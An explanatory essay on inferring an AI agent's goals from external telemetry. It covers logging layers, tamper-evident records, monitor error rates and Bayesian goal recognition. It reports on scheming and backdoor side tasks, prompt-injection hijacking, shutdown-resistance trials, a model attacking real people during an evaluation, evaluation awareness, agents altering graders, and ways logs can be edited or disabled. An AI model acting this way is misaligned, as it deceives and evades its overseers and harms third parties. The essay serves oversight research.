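# Auditing an AI agent's goals from external telemetry

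## What an outside overseer sees and tries to infer

Auditing an AI agent's goals from external telemetry means working out what the agent was trying to achieve from records of what it did. An AI agent here is a language model that can call tools, send network requests, change files and write messages. External telemetry is the record of those actions and their effects. It is collected outside the model and doesn't include the model's reasoning, weights (the numbers set by training) or activations (the numbers it computes while running). Third-party overseers, who neither built nor operate the agent, are the most likely to depend on these records. They include outside auditors, regulators and platforms on which the agent acts. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls the wider subject monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people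 can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

Suppose a company asks an agent to create a storage area (a "bucket", in Amazon's cloud) for its quarterly reports, and to let the reporting program write to it. The agent works in Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from text files. An invented log of the job might run:

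1. Read `main.tf`, the file that lists the company's buckets.
2. Read `iam.tf`, the file that sets who may do what.
3. Edit `main.tf`: add a bucket named `quarterly-reports`.
4. Edit `iam.tf`: add a role named `report-writer`, with permission for every action on every bucket.
5. Run `terraform apply`, which puts both changes into effect.
6. Tell the user that the bucket is live and the reporting program can write to it.

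Entry 4 grants far more access than the job needs. Engineers in a hurry write permissions this broad because they are short and they work, and a model that learned from engineers' code may well do the same. But an agent that wanted a way into the payroll bucket next month would write the same line and send the same cheerful message, so an overseer can't tell from the six entries which explanation is right.

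Researchers build such pairs on purpose. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, tested monitoring programs on agents in five software settings. In one setting, a sample assignment to add a bucket through Terraform is paired with a secret assignment to insert a backdoor with administrator privileges. The researchers chose flagrant side tasks, so their logs should usually look worse than the one above. The annotators' guideline in *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for agents with hidden aims, describes a subtler case, in which an agent told to fix a bug adds needless complexity that makes the system harder for anyone else to understand and the agent harder to replace. Unlike an overseer, who has only the log, experimenters know about the hidden task because they planted it.

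### Four kinds of access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that an investigation depends more on what the investigator can access than on what type of system failed. In its running example, a financial firm deploys another company's model as an assistant, which steers clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, instructions an attacker slipped into its input, a model update, or a weak check on the transaction tool. Several of these causes have little to do with any goal the model might have. The firm can compare logs, prompts and stored documents, and replay the parts it controls. The model's provider can test whether poisoned data produced the behaviour. A regulator who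 sees only the harmful outputs has to reason from a stand-in model, and reaches a much less certain conclusion.

An overseer trying to infer an agent's goals may have any of four kinds of access. The most limited is telemetry alone, which lets the overseer read what happened but not question the model or run it again. A bank or code-hosting site has this access without asking anyone because it logs every request it receives, but it sees only the agent's activity on its own systems. The company that deploys the agent usually has the most complete telemetry, along with the prompts.

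An overseer who can query the model can also run experiments by setting up a situation, watching what the model does, then changing one detail and trying again. Anyone with an account on a public model can do some of this, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside parties often get no more access than that, and get it only at the developer's discretion. The model behind a public account may also differ from the agent under investigation, which had its own instructions, tools and history. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that providers update models without announcing it, so an experiment in October may not reproduce an incident from July.

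The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Developers have access to it and decide how much to show outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report that draws on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) rate it the most informative signal now available. They regard monitoring actions alone as a minimum, adequate where harmful actions are plainly incriminating but otherwise insufficient. Storf and colleagues nevertheless withheld the chain of thought from their monitors because they worried that it may not match the computation that drives the model, that training can make it illegible, and that future models may not write any. If they are right, even developers will sometimes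 lack usable reasoning text, as outsiders do when developers withhold it.

Developers normally keep weights and training data private, though some publish weights. An investigator who has both can compare versions of a model, examine its activations and trace behaviour back to training examples. Taylor and colleagues think that methods for reading a model's internals are promising but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere.

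Most of the literature classifies access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but authors define these categories differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count records of tool calls as grey-box evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies access to the chain of thought as grey-box, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) allows it under black-box access. A platform that holds tool-call records but cannot query the model fits none of these schemes well.

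Researchers also disagree about how much access regulators have. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the typical regulator has black-box access, while Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, say regulators have grey- or white-box access. This may be partly because Dehghantanha and Homayoun picture a team that arrives after an incident, whereas Vadlamani and colleagues have routine compliance checks in mind. Under one existing arrangement, regulators get modest access. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, with five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation (TNW, 2026). Voluntary agreements can give outsiders more access. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations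 for AI monitoring*, describe independent evaluators who work inside a developer and test its safety claims, with a first pilot at OpenAI.

Some overseers have no access arrangement at all and rely on what users make public. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected 183,420 transcripts that users had posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that pointed to hidden or misaligned aims or related behaviour. This method needs nobody's permission, but it finds only what users noticed and chose to post, which is a serious limit when overseers are looking for concealment.

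### Goal, intent and covert goal pursuit

For an overseer's purposes, a goal is an outcome that an agent's choices favour across varied situations. Intent is the goal behind one action or one track, where a track is a time-ordered series of positions attributed to a single ship, aircraft or drone. Neither definition requires a model to want things as people do. Under both, six log entries from one afternoon cannot establish a goal, because they cover a single situation.

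MacDermott and colleagues proposed a formal version of the behavioural approach, in which a system is goal-directed towards a utility function (a score for outcomes) to the extent that one can predict its decisions by supposing that it optimises that function. By this measure, a mouse that turns towards the cheese at every junction of a maze is more goal-directed towards cheese than one that turns at random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. If the cheese is removed from the maze, wandering and cheese-seeking look the same. It is also unclear whether the mouse wants cheese in general, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that the measure describes only how well a model of the agent fits the agent.

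An overseer can probably accept that, since a description that predicts what the agent will do next is useful whatever its metaphysics. But the worry about how specifically to describe a goal applies to the Terraform log. The agent might have wanted the payroll data, access to everything, or just an end to permission errors. Formal proofs that behaviour underdetermines goals show that the difficulty is general. A cautious overseer would therefore report a goal no more specifically than the evidence allows. For example, the overseer could report as a finding that the agent took wider access than the task needed in eleven jobs out of twelve, but saying that the agent seeks power would be a guess about why.

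Covert goal pursuit means acting towards an undisclosed goal while appearing to do the assigned task. It overlaps with scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They define covertness as concealment from human oversight, and misalignment as a difference between the system's goals and the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. The *SchemeArena* guideline is narrower and requires a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. Covert goal pursuit does not require a long-term goal or one that the model formed itself. In another of Storf and colleagues' settings, the agent is assigned to transfer funds, but a prompt injection (instructions planted in material the agent reads) gives it the hidden task of leaking account details. A hijacked agent's log may look the same as the log of an agent that formed the plan itself.

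### Rules, aims and behaviour elsewhere

The easiest question to answer from a log is whether the agent broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) treats this as a mechanical check with three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If the company forbids roles that can access every bucket, entry 4 is a violation, whatever the reason for it. If the company requires a person to approve permission changes, the overseer can't tell whether the agent complied, because the log has no field for approvals.

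Inferring an agent's goal takes comparisons as well as records. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, several of which sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The log of one such trial would show that the model disabled a script, but not whether it was protecting itself or trying to finish the job under two conflicting instructions. Varying the prompt helped the experimenters distinguish these explanations. Resistance changed with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown, and models obeyed that instruction less when it was in the system prompt, where operators put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This sensitivity to the prompt counts against a strong, fixed drive to survive, though a weak one remains possible. An overseer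 who has only telemetry cannot run these variations and has to rely on any that occur in the agent's ordinary work.

Predicting what the agent would do somewhere else is even harder. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust) against real people who had no part in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated copies of the evaluation, read its reasoning and questioned it about the scope of its task. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Richer access did not simply settle how the model would act, because its answers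 would have wrongly predicted restraint.

Another weakness of tests as a guide to behaviour elsewhere is that a model may recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings from inside the model linked a concrete choice it made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, this changes behaviour. An overseer with only external telemetry would see the choices but not the internal readings.

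### Counting a monitor's errors

No overseer can read every log, so a program usually reads them first. An action-only monitor is such a program, typically itself a language model, that scores an agent's actions for suspicion without seeing its chain of thought. Storf and colleagues' monitors gave each run a score from 1 to 10. The overseer picks a threshold, and any run that reaches it raises an alarm. Imagine 1,000 runs, 100 of which involve a hidden goal:

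| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No hidden goal | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that raise one, 45 of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all watched cases that are real, which is 10% in this table. Precision is the share of alarms that are real cases, 80 of 125, or 64%. It falls as real cases become rarer, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. A nuisance alert, by contrast, is correct by its rule but needs no action, as when a rule against over-broad permissions flags an honest engineer's test account that nobody will use again.

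A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more hidden goals. The same monitor might catch 50 of the hidden goals with 9 false alarms at a strict setting, and 95 with 270 false alarms at a laxer one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, while a good monitor's curve rises steeply at the left edge. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, counting ties as half. Storf and colleagues concentrated on false-alarm rates below 20%, reasoning that higher rates would produce too many alarms for human reviewers to handle. The curve cannot give precision, because precision also depends on the base rate, which the curve doesn't include.

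Filling in the table requires knowing which runs had a hidden goal. Storf and colleagues knew because they had assigned the side tasks and could check by program whether each one had succeeded. They dropped the runs in which the side task failed, about 49% of those with one, so their detection rates apply only to hidden tasks that succeeded. In deployment, the overseer sees only the bottom row, 125 runs with an alarm and 875 without. Investigation can show which alarms are true, but hardly anyone investigates the runs without an alarm, which include the 20 missed cases.

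### Ships, aircraft and drones as comparisons

People who watch ships, aircraft and drones have long had to infer intent from the outside. A coastguard officer has to judge from a vessel's track whether it is fishing, waiting for a berth or meeting a smuggler. The track is often assembled from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcast by which ships report their identity and position. Air traffic controllers can compare a flight with its declared plan, which is close to comparing an agent with its assigned task. Crews who operate counter-UAS equipment, which detects and tracks unmanned aircraft and sometimes stops them, may have very little time to judge what a drone is for. In all three fields, some operators lie about where they are or what they are doing. Inspections and arrests sometimes reveal the truth, so these fields have real cases with known answers, which agent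 monitoring mostly lacks.

The comparison with ship tracking is weakest when predicting what can happen next. A ship making 15 knots will travel about two and a half nautical miles at most in the next ten minutes, since no ship can speed up by much. If its reported position is outside that range, the watcher can tell that the report is mistaken or false without knowing the captain's motives. An agent that has just read a spreadsheet may next send an email, delete a database or start a hundred copies of itself. Permissions and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) narrow the choice, but unlike physical limits, they can be misconfigured. An overseer who may query the model can partly compensate by doing something close to rerunning a decision under changed conditions, as often as the budget allows, which is impossible with a ship's captain. An overseer with only telemetry can't run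 such tests and still has no physical limits that narrow what the agent might do next.

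## Recording an agent's actions, and who may read the record

A single action usually leaves several partial records, and different parties hold them. When the agent in the Terraform example ran `terraform apply`, it sent a line of text to its tool layer, the software that turns a model's output into commands. The tool layer handed the command to the operating system, which started Terraform. Terraform contacted Amazon over the network, and Amazon created the bucket and the role. With ordinary logging at each stage, the records would look roughly like this:

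| Layer | What it records | What it omits | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool layer | The command, its printed output, the time and the session | Anything the command did without printing it | The deployer, or the vendor of the agent software |
| Operating system | That Terraform started, under which user account, and which files it opened | The assignment, and what the changes mean | The deployer, or the company that hosts the machine |
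| Network | The addresses contacted, the times and the amounts of data | The content, because of encryption | The deployer or its hosting company |
| Receiving service (Amazon) | The requests to create a bucket and a role, the permissions, the credential and the sender's address | Everything that happened on the company's own machines | Amazon, which lets the account holder read it |

The tool layer's record of `terraform apply` is fairly good. It would be much worse if the agent had written and run a script, because the tool layer might record only `python cleanup.py`, while the script's forty network requests appeared in the records of lower layers. An agent that works from a command line can do almost anything through scripts. Operating-system records capture more of what a script does, but they are bulky and hard to interpret, and an agent with administrator rights on the machine may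 be able to switch them off.

Amazon's record is the hardest for the agent to tamper with, because it sits on Amazon's machines, but it has gaps too. By default, Amazon logs the creation of buckets and roles, but customers have to switch on logging for reads of files inside a bucket. If somebody later used the over-broad role from entry 4 to read payroll files, the default log would show that they took up the role, but not what they read.

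A log can also list every action and still be nearly useless. Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage (whether an action appears in the record) from fidelity (whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct it). A log that notes each database call but omits the query and the data returned has good coverage but poor fidelity. They also worry that a log may omit stages of an action. In their example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email and a person approves the new version. If the log holds only the email that was sent, it gives no sign that an earlier draft was blocked. That draft is more useful than the approved one for inferring the agent's goal, since it is probably closer to what the agent would have done unsupervised. When a log contains no blocked draft, the overseer often can't tell whether nothing was blocked or the blocked draft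 wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues leave that problem open.

### Joining records into one history

An overseer can infer an agent's goal only from its behavior across varied situations, so the overseer needs to know which records belong to the same agent. An investigator working back from Amazon's log would start with the credential and internet address on the request to create the role. The company's network log may show which machine was using that address at the time. The operating system's log may show which process on that machine opened the connection, and the tool layer's log may show which session started the process and who assigned the work. Each step from one log to the next relies on a shared identifier or synchronized clocks.

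Sharing accounts is the simplest way to lose the link between a logged action and the agent that took it. If five agents and two engineers all use one Amazon key, Amazon's log shows only that the key was used. Giving each agent its own key, or a new one for each session, fixes most of this and takes little effort. Logs stored inside a short-lived sandbox are lost when the job ends and the system deletes the sandbox. The next sandbox may receive the same address, so an investigator who matches records by address alone could blame the wrong agent.

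Tracing an action to its source is harder still when several agents work together. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent. The second agent picks a third-party skill (an add-on that gives agents a new ability), which calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log shows which agent made the call, but not who set the task or that the agent chose the skill during the task. If the delegating agent had the hidden aim, the log implicates the wrong agent. When agents produce an outcome jointly, there may be no single chain to recover, so the investigator has to map who passed what to whom. Even a single agent can cause confusion if it serves several users, because material it saved for one can resurface in its work for another, even without an attacker.

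### Identifying the model behind an agent

Even a history joined without error may not reveal which model produced it. Many agent services hide the model behind their own brand, and a dishonest provider could swap in a cheaper one. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether execution traces (tool inputs, error messages and outcomes) can identify the model.

Their method relies on differences in how model families split text into tokens, the chunks that models read and write. The auditor tells the agent to copy an awkward string exactly into a tool's input, such as an identifier with an invisible character in the middle. Some models garble the string, and a strict tool rejects it with an error that the agent sees before trying again. Llama-3-8B often cut the string short and kept failing. Llama-3-70B, which splits text identically, more often added the missing escape characters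 and recovered.

From practice runs, Zhao and colleagues estimated how likely each candidate model M is to produce each initial outcome E, and how likely each repair r is, given the repair before it. The probability of a whole trace is then

P(trace | M) = P(E | M) × P(r₁ | E, M) × P(r₂ | r₁, E, M) × …

For each string, the auditor takes the logarithm and divides it by the number of repairs, so that strings with many repairs don't dominate. The auditor then adds up the results for all the strings and picks the model with the highest total.

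The experiment used GPT-4o, Mistral-7B, and two sizes each of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. Every model except GPT-4o was told to pose as GPT-4o. With 50 strings, the method identified the right model 96.0% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing and 29.6% for a classifier based on writing style. Accuracy was 92.8% with ten strings and 65.2% with one. The order of the repairs mattered a good deal, as counting them without regard to order gave 77.0%. Using only the initial outcome gave 66.8%, and did no better than chance at telling apart two sizes of the same model family.

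These figures may overstate how well the method works. All six models date from 2024, and the right answer was always on the list of candidates. Only 50 strings were available for testing, so every 50-string trial used the same ones, and the averages don't show how much the result would vary with different strings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software that tidies up a tool's input could suppress part of the signal.

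A more basic obstacle for an overseer with only telemetry is that someone has to send the strings. Ordinary logs also contain errors and repairs, so a passive version seems possible, but all the experiments used planted strings. The method also identifies the model rather than the agent, so it probably couldn't distinguish two agents that run on the same model under different instructions, even if their aims were very different.

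### Protecting the record

The tool layer's log often sits on the machine where the agent works, so an agent with the right permissions could edit it. As with a ship's AIS broadcast, the party under observation supplies the information. Nian and colleagues grade protection in four levels. At the first, the log has no protection, and anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The second, an append-only log, prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. The third, hash chaining, exposes edits, and the fourth, signing, lets an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the agent oversight approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident records.

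A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and almost any change to the data produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone rewrites entry 4 of the Terraform log to show narrower permissions, h₄ changes and no longer matches the value that went into h₅. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 4 onwards, or delete the last few entries, and the chain will look intact. The usual remedies are to give the latest hash to an outsider regularly, or to sign the records with a key that neither the agent nor its operator can reach, but these don't help with actions that were never logged.

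Recording each action before it happens narrows that gap, since an agent that switches off logging will already have left a record of the request. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It keeps signed, hash-chained records of these decisions. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, which is very little compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The timing result is more convincing, because the attacks were hand-picked. A program at this layer also may not see what a script does once it allows a call such as `python cleanup.py`.

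Nian and colleagues ran an automated security scan on six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to gauge the state of public agent software. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. Nian and colleagues concede that this is indirect evidence about logging, but argue that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That seems right, but a scanner's findings are not confirmed flaws. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and most of the six are research projects that were not designed with auditors in mind.

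When logs are missing altogether, implicit execution tracing may still suggest which agent wrote which passage and in what order, if someone set it up beforehand. The method, which Nian and colleagues also describe, slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a way that only the holder of a key can detect. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens in the final text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, although rival methods reached 4.2% at most. If this lower range is a plain share of correct answers, it is about what guessing among four to six agents would achieve. The method can't establish whether an agent broke a rule, nor can it repair an altered record.

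### What logs add to pass/fail scores

Evaluators have often looked only at whether an agent finished its task. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which the agent plays an airline's customer service representative. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and must follow company policy. An agent's score is the share of tasks it gets right on all five attempts.

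The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an official answer that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a score of about 1.6% on the flawed ones. Some rise was inevitable, because the search began with tasks that almost no agent passed. But the researchers checked the tasks by hand, and another team had already found many of the same errors. An overseer with only the scores could easily have blamed the models for failures that the test caused.

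The logs also showed differences in conduct between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, yet GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. From other evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues collected cases that a pass mark does not distinguish from honest work, in which agents found the answers in blog posts, took a fix from a project's own history or altered the code that graded them.

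An overseer could find an improper refund in external telemetry without reading the agent's reasoning, but only by comparing the refund with the policy. Kirgis and colleagues insist that deciding whether an agent cheated requires the full set of instructions it received. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that they could properly interpret their logs from 40 hacking exercises only with the full context of the evaluation. A platform that sees an agent's requests usually has neither the policy nor the instructions. Kirgis and colleagues also count the chain of thought as part of a log and think it especially useful for spotting intent, so their case for reading logs is partly a case for reading more than external telemetry.

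### Who may read the record

Access to logs and access to models are separate rights, and querying a model won't recover what an agent did months ago if nobody kept the log.

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act don't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and deploy those systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that count because they are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that manages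 cloud storage for an ordinary company would probably not count as high-risk. Where the duties apply, public authorities will be able to request the logs, but the Act gives private auditors no general right to them.

The same regulation gave the AI Office more power over the systems it supervises directly, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A new Article 75a allows the office to appoint outside auditors and to order companies to give access to their AI systems, explain them, and retain data and documents. A retention order could stop a company from deleting logs during an investigation, but only if the company had made them. Article 92 of the AI Act separately lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

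American state laws give outsiders less access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. As signed, neither law gives outside auditors a right to read an agent's logs or query a model.

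*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments, with signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026), the companies put their own safety controls in place and submit them to internal and independent outside review. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, but that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The dated commitments do not specify whether auditors may read agents' logs or query the models. Because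 the review concerns a company's controls, an auditor could confirm that monitoring exists without examining what any particular agent was trying to do.

Kirgis and colleagues propose that developers release redacted logs of their own evaluations by default, but give access only to independent evaluators where privacy or trade secrets are at stake. This would open up test logs, but deployers hold most records of agents at work. Deployers have their own customers' data to protect, and a private auditor will generally need a contract to read these records.

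## Scoring candidate goals against a sequence of actions

An overseer with a usable log can try to work out which goal it fits. Goal recognition does this by computing which of a set of candidate goals best explains the observed actions. The overseer lists the goals the agent might have, then works out how costly the observed actions would be for an agent pursuing each one. Those costs become likelihoods, where a likelihood is the probability of seeing such actions if the agent had that goal. Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with the overseer's prior beliefs:

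P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the total gives posterior probabilities, which add up to 1.

Scoring goals this way relies on agents tending not to waste effort. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, mention a chef who sends a cook to fetch two eggs. Fetching eggs is equally a step towards a frittata or a soufflé, so it makes both more likely than a salad but doesn't help to choose between them.

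### From costs to probabilities

Real agents take detours, and a method that allowed only the cheapest route to each goal would soon reject every goal on the list. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, used a softer rule, the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is an action and g is the goal. Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and then continuing towards g. Each step subtracts 1 from the value, so shorter routes have higher values. β sets how reliably the agent prefers them. Suppose the agent has two actions, one that leads to the goal in three steps in total and one that takes five. With β = 1, it picks the shorter route e² (about 7.4) times as often as the longer one, or 88% of the time. With β = 0 it picks at random, and with a very large β it almost always picks the shorter route.

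To score a whole track, the overseer multiplies the probabilities of its successive actions under each goal. This requires a value of Q for every situation, action and goal, and a record without gaps. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, avoid both requirements by comparing whole plans. They run a planner, a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions leading to a goal, twice for each candidate goal G. One run finds the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O in the right order, possibly with others in between. The other finds the cost of the cheapest plan that does not contain them. The likelihood depends on the difference:

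Δ = cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The run without O matters because an action can fit a goal without being evidence for it. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent that can't move diagonally starts below three possible destinations and takes a step up. That step lies on a shortest path to each of them, but an agent headed for the left or right destination could have started sideways without taking a longer path. Every shortest path to the destination straight above starts with a step up, so that destination gets the highest score.

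A file-access log shows an agent at the company from the Terraform example listing the `finance` folder and then opening `finance/index.csv`, which gives the location of every finance file. The overseer thinks of three possible goals, treats them as equally likely, gives each action a cost of 1 and sets β = 1.

| Candidate goal | Steps with the two actions | Steps without them | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
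|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the quarterly report | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Copy the payroll file | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Delete old temporary files | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The report draws on several scattered files, so using the index saves an agent two steps. An agent looking for the payroll would need no more steps if it looked in the staff subfolder instead, and an agent deleting temporary files doesn't need the index at all. The likelihoods add up to 1.50, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors.

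The probability of payroll theft is still one third, the same as its prior, so the log provides no evidence for or against the possibility that probably matters most. The posteriors also depend on β and the priors, which the overseer had to choose. With β = 0.5, the posterior for the report falls to 0.49 and the posterior for deletion rises to 0.18. With β = 1 and priors of 89% for the report, 10% for deletion and 1% for payroll theft, the posterior for theft is about 0.6%.

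Ramírez and Geffner's formula is an approximation because it uses only the optimal plan that contains the observed actions and the optimal plan that doesn't. They point out that if a goal has four equally optimal plans and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of 50% instead of the correct 25%. Software tasks often have dozens of equally short solutions, so the error could be larger there.

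They tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one, which is close to the subject of this audit, a hacker with 180 possible actions across up to 20 machines tries to break in, vandalise, steal information or do some combination of these. In another, an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. The table gives the average number of goals that tied for most likely when the planner computed exact costs. The true goal was always among them.

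| Share of actions seen | Hacker (15 goals on average) | Word tower (20 goals) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 6 |
| 30% | 1.13 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.23 |
| 70% | 1 | 1.27 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.13 |

Identifying the hacker's goal from about two actions, a tenth of an 18-step plan, is impressive, but the simulated hacker followed an optimal plan and the method had a complete and correct list of its possible goals. Each figure also averages only 15 problems. The word-tower results depended heavily on accurate plan costs. When a faster planner stopped at the first plan it found, the true goal was never among the goals ranked most likely with 10% of the actions visible, and was among them only 73% of the time with every action visible. The method still worked on the hacker problems with the same shortcut.

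### When the true goal is not on the list

Suppose the agent with the finance index was mapping the company's sensitive files for later use. Every plan for that goal involves reading the index, so the likelihood is 1. If the overseer had listed this fourth goal and given all four equal priors, it would have had the highest posterior probability, 0.40, ahead of the report at 0.35. But the overseer didn't think of it, so Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the three listed goals, and the report, the innocent explanation, gets 0.59.

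More evidence can make the mistake worse. Suppose the agent then opens dozens of files that none of the three listed goals requires, and the cost differences become 4, 6 and 8. The likelihoods are now 0.018, 0.0025 and 0.0003, and the posterior for the report rises to 0.86. The overseer is now more confident that the agent's goal is the report, even though an agent writing a report would behave this way less than 2% of the time.

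It is sensible to check the likelihoods before dividing by their total. If they are all much lower than those of other logs of the same length, the list may be missing a goal. The logs should be the same length because multiplying the probabilities of individual actions gives any long log a tiny likelihood. The overseer can also add "something else" to the list, but there is no principled way to decide how likely the observed actions would be under an unspecified goal.

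Low likelihoods can also come from an agent that is merely clumsy. Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind or remembered an errand, but a model that allows only single, fixed destinations as goals can explain her only as an erratic walker with a low β. An overseer who estimates β from the log risks the same error, because a covert side task will look like noise.

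Baker and colleagues (2009) had people watch dots move through simple mazes and judge where the dots were heading. They compared models with a single fixed goal, goals that could change, and subgoals on the way to a final destination. When people saw several tracks that started in different places but all detoured through the same spot, the subgoal model fitted the tracks far better than the single-goal model (a log-likelihood of −237 against −457) and came closest to people's predictions. An unexplained detour that recurs across an agent's jobs is therefore better evidence of a hidden subgoal than one long detour, provided the overseer's model allows for subgoals. That is easy in a maze, where any square could be the subgoal, but nobody has a comparable list of possible subgoals for a company's computer systems.

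### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to work without a list of candidate goals. It estimates a reward function from the agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent is pursuing that reward. The function gives each situation a number for how much the agent favours it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by describing every reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

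Let a* be the action that the agent takes in situation s, and let V(s′) be the total future reward it can expect from situation s′ if it carries on as observed. For its behaviour to be optimal, a* must do at least as well as every alternative a:

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

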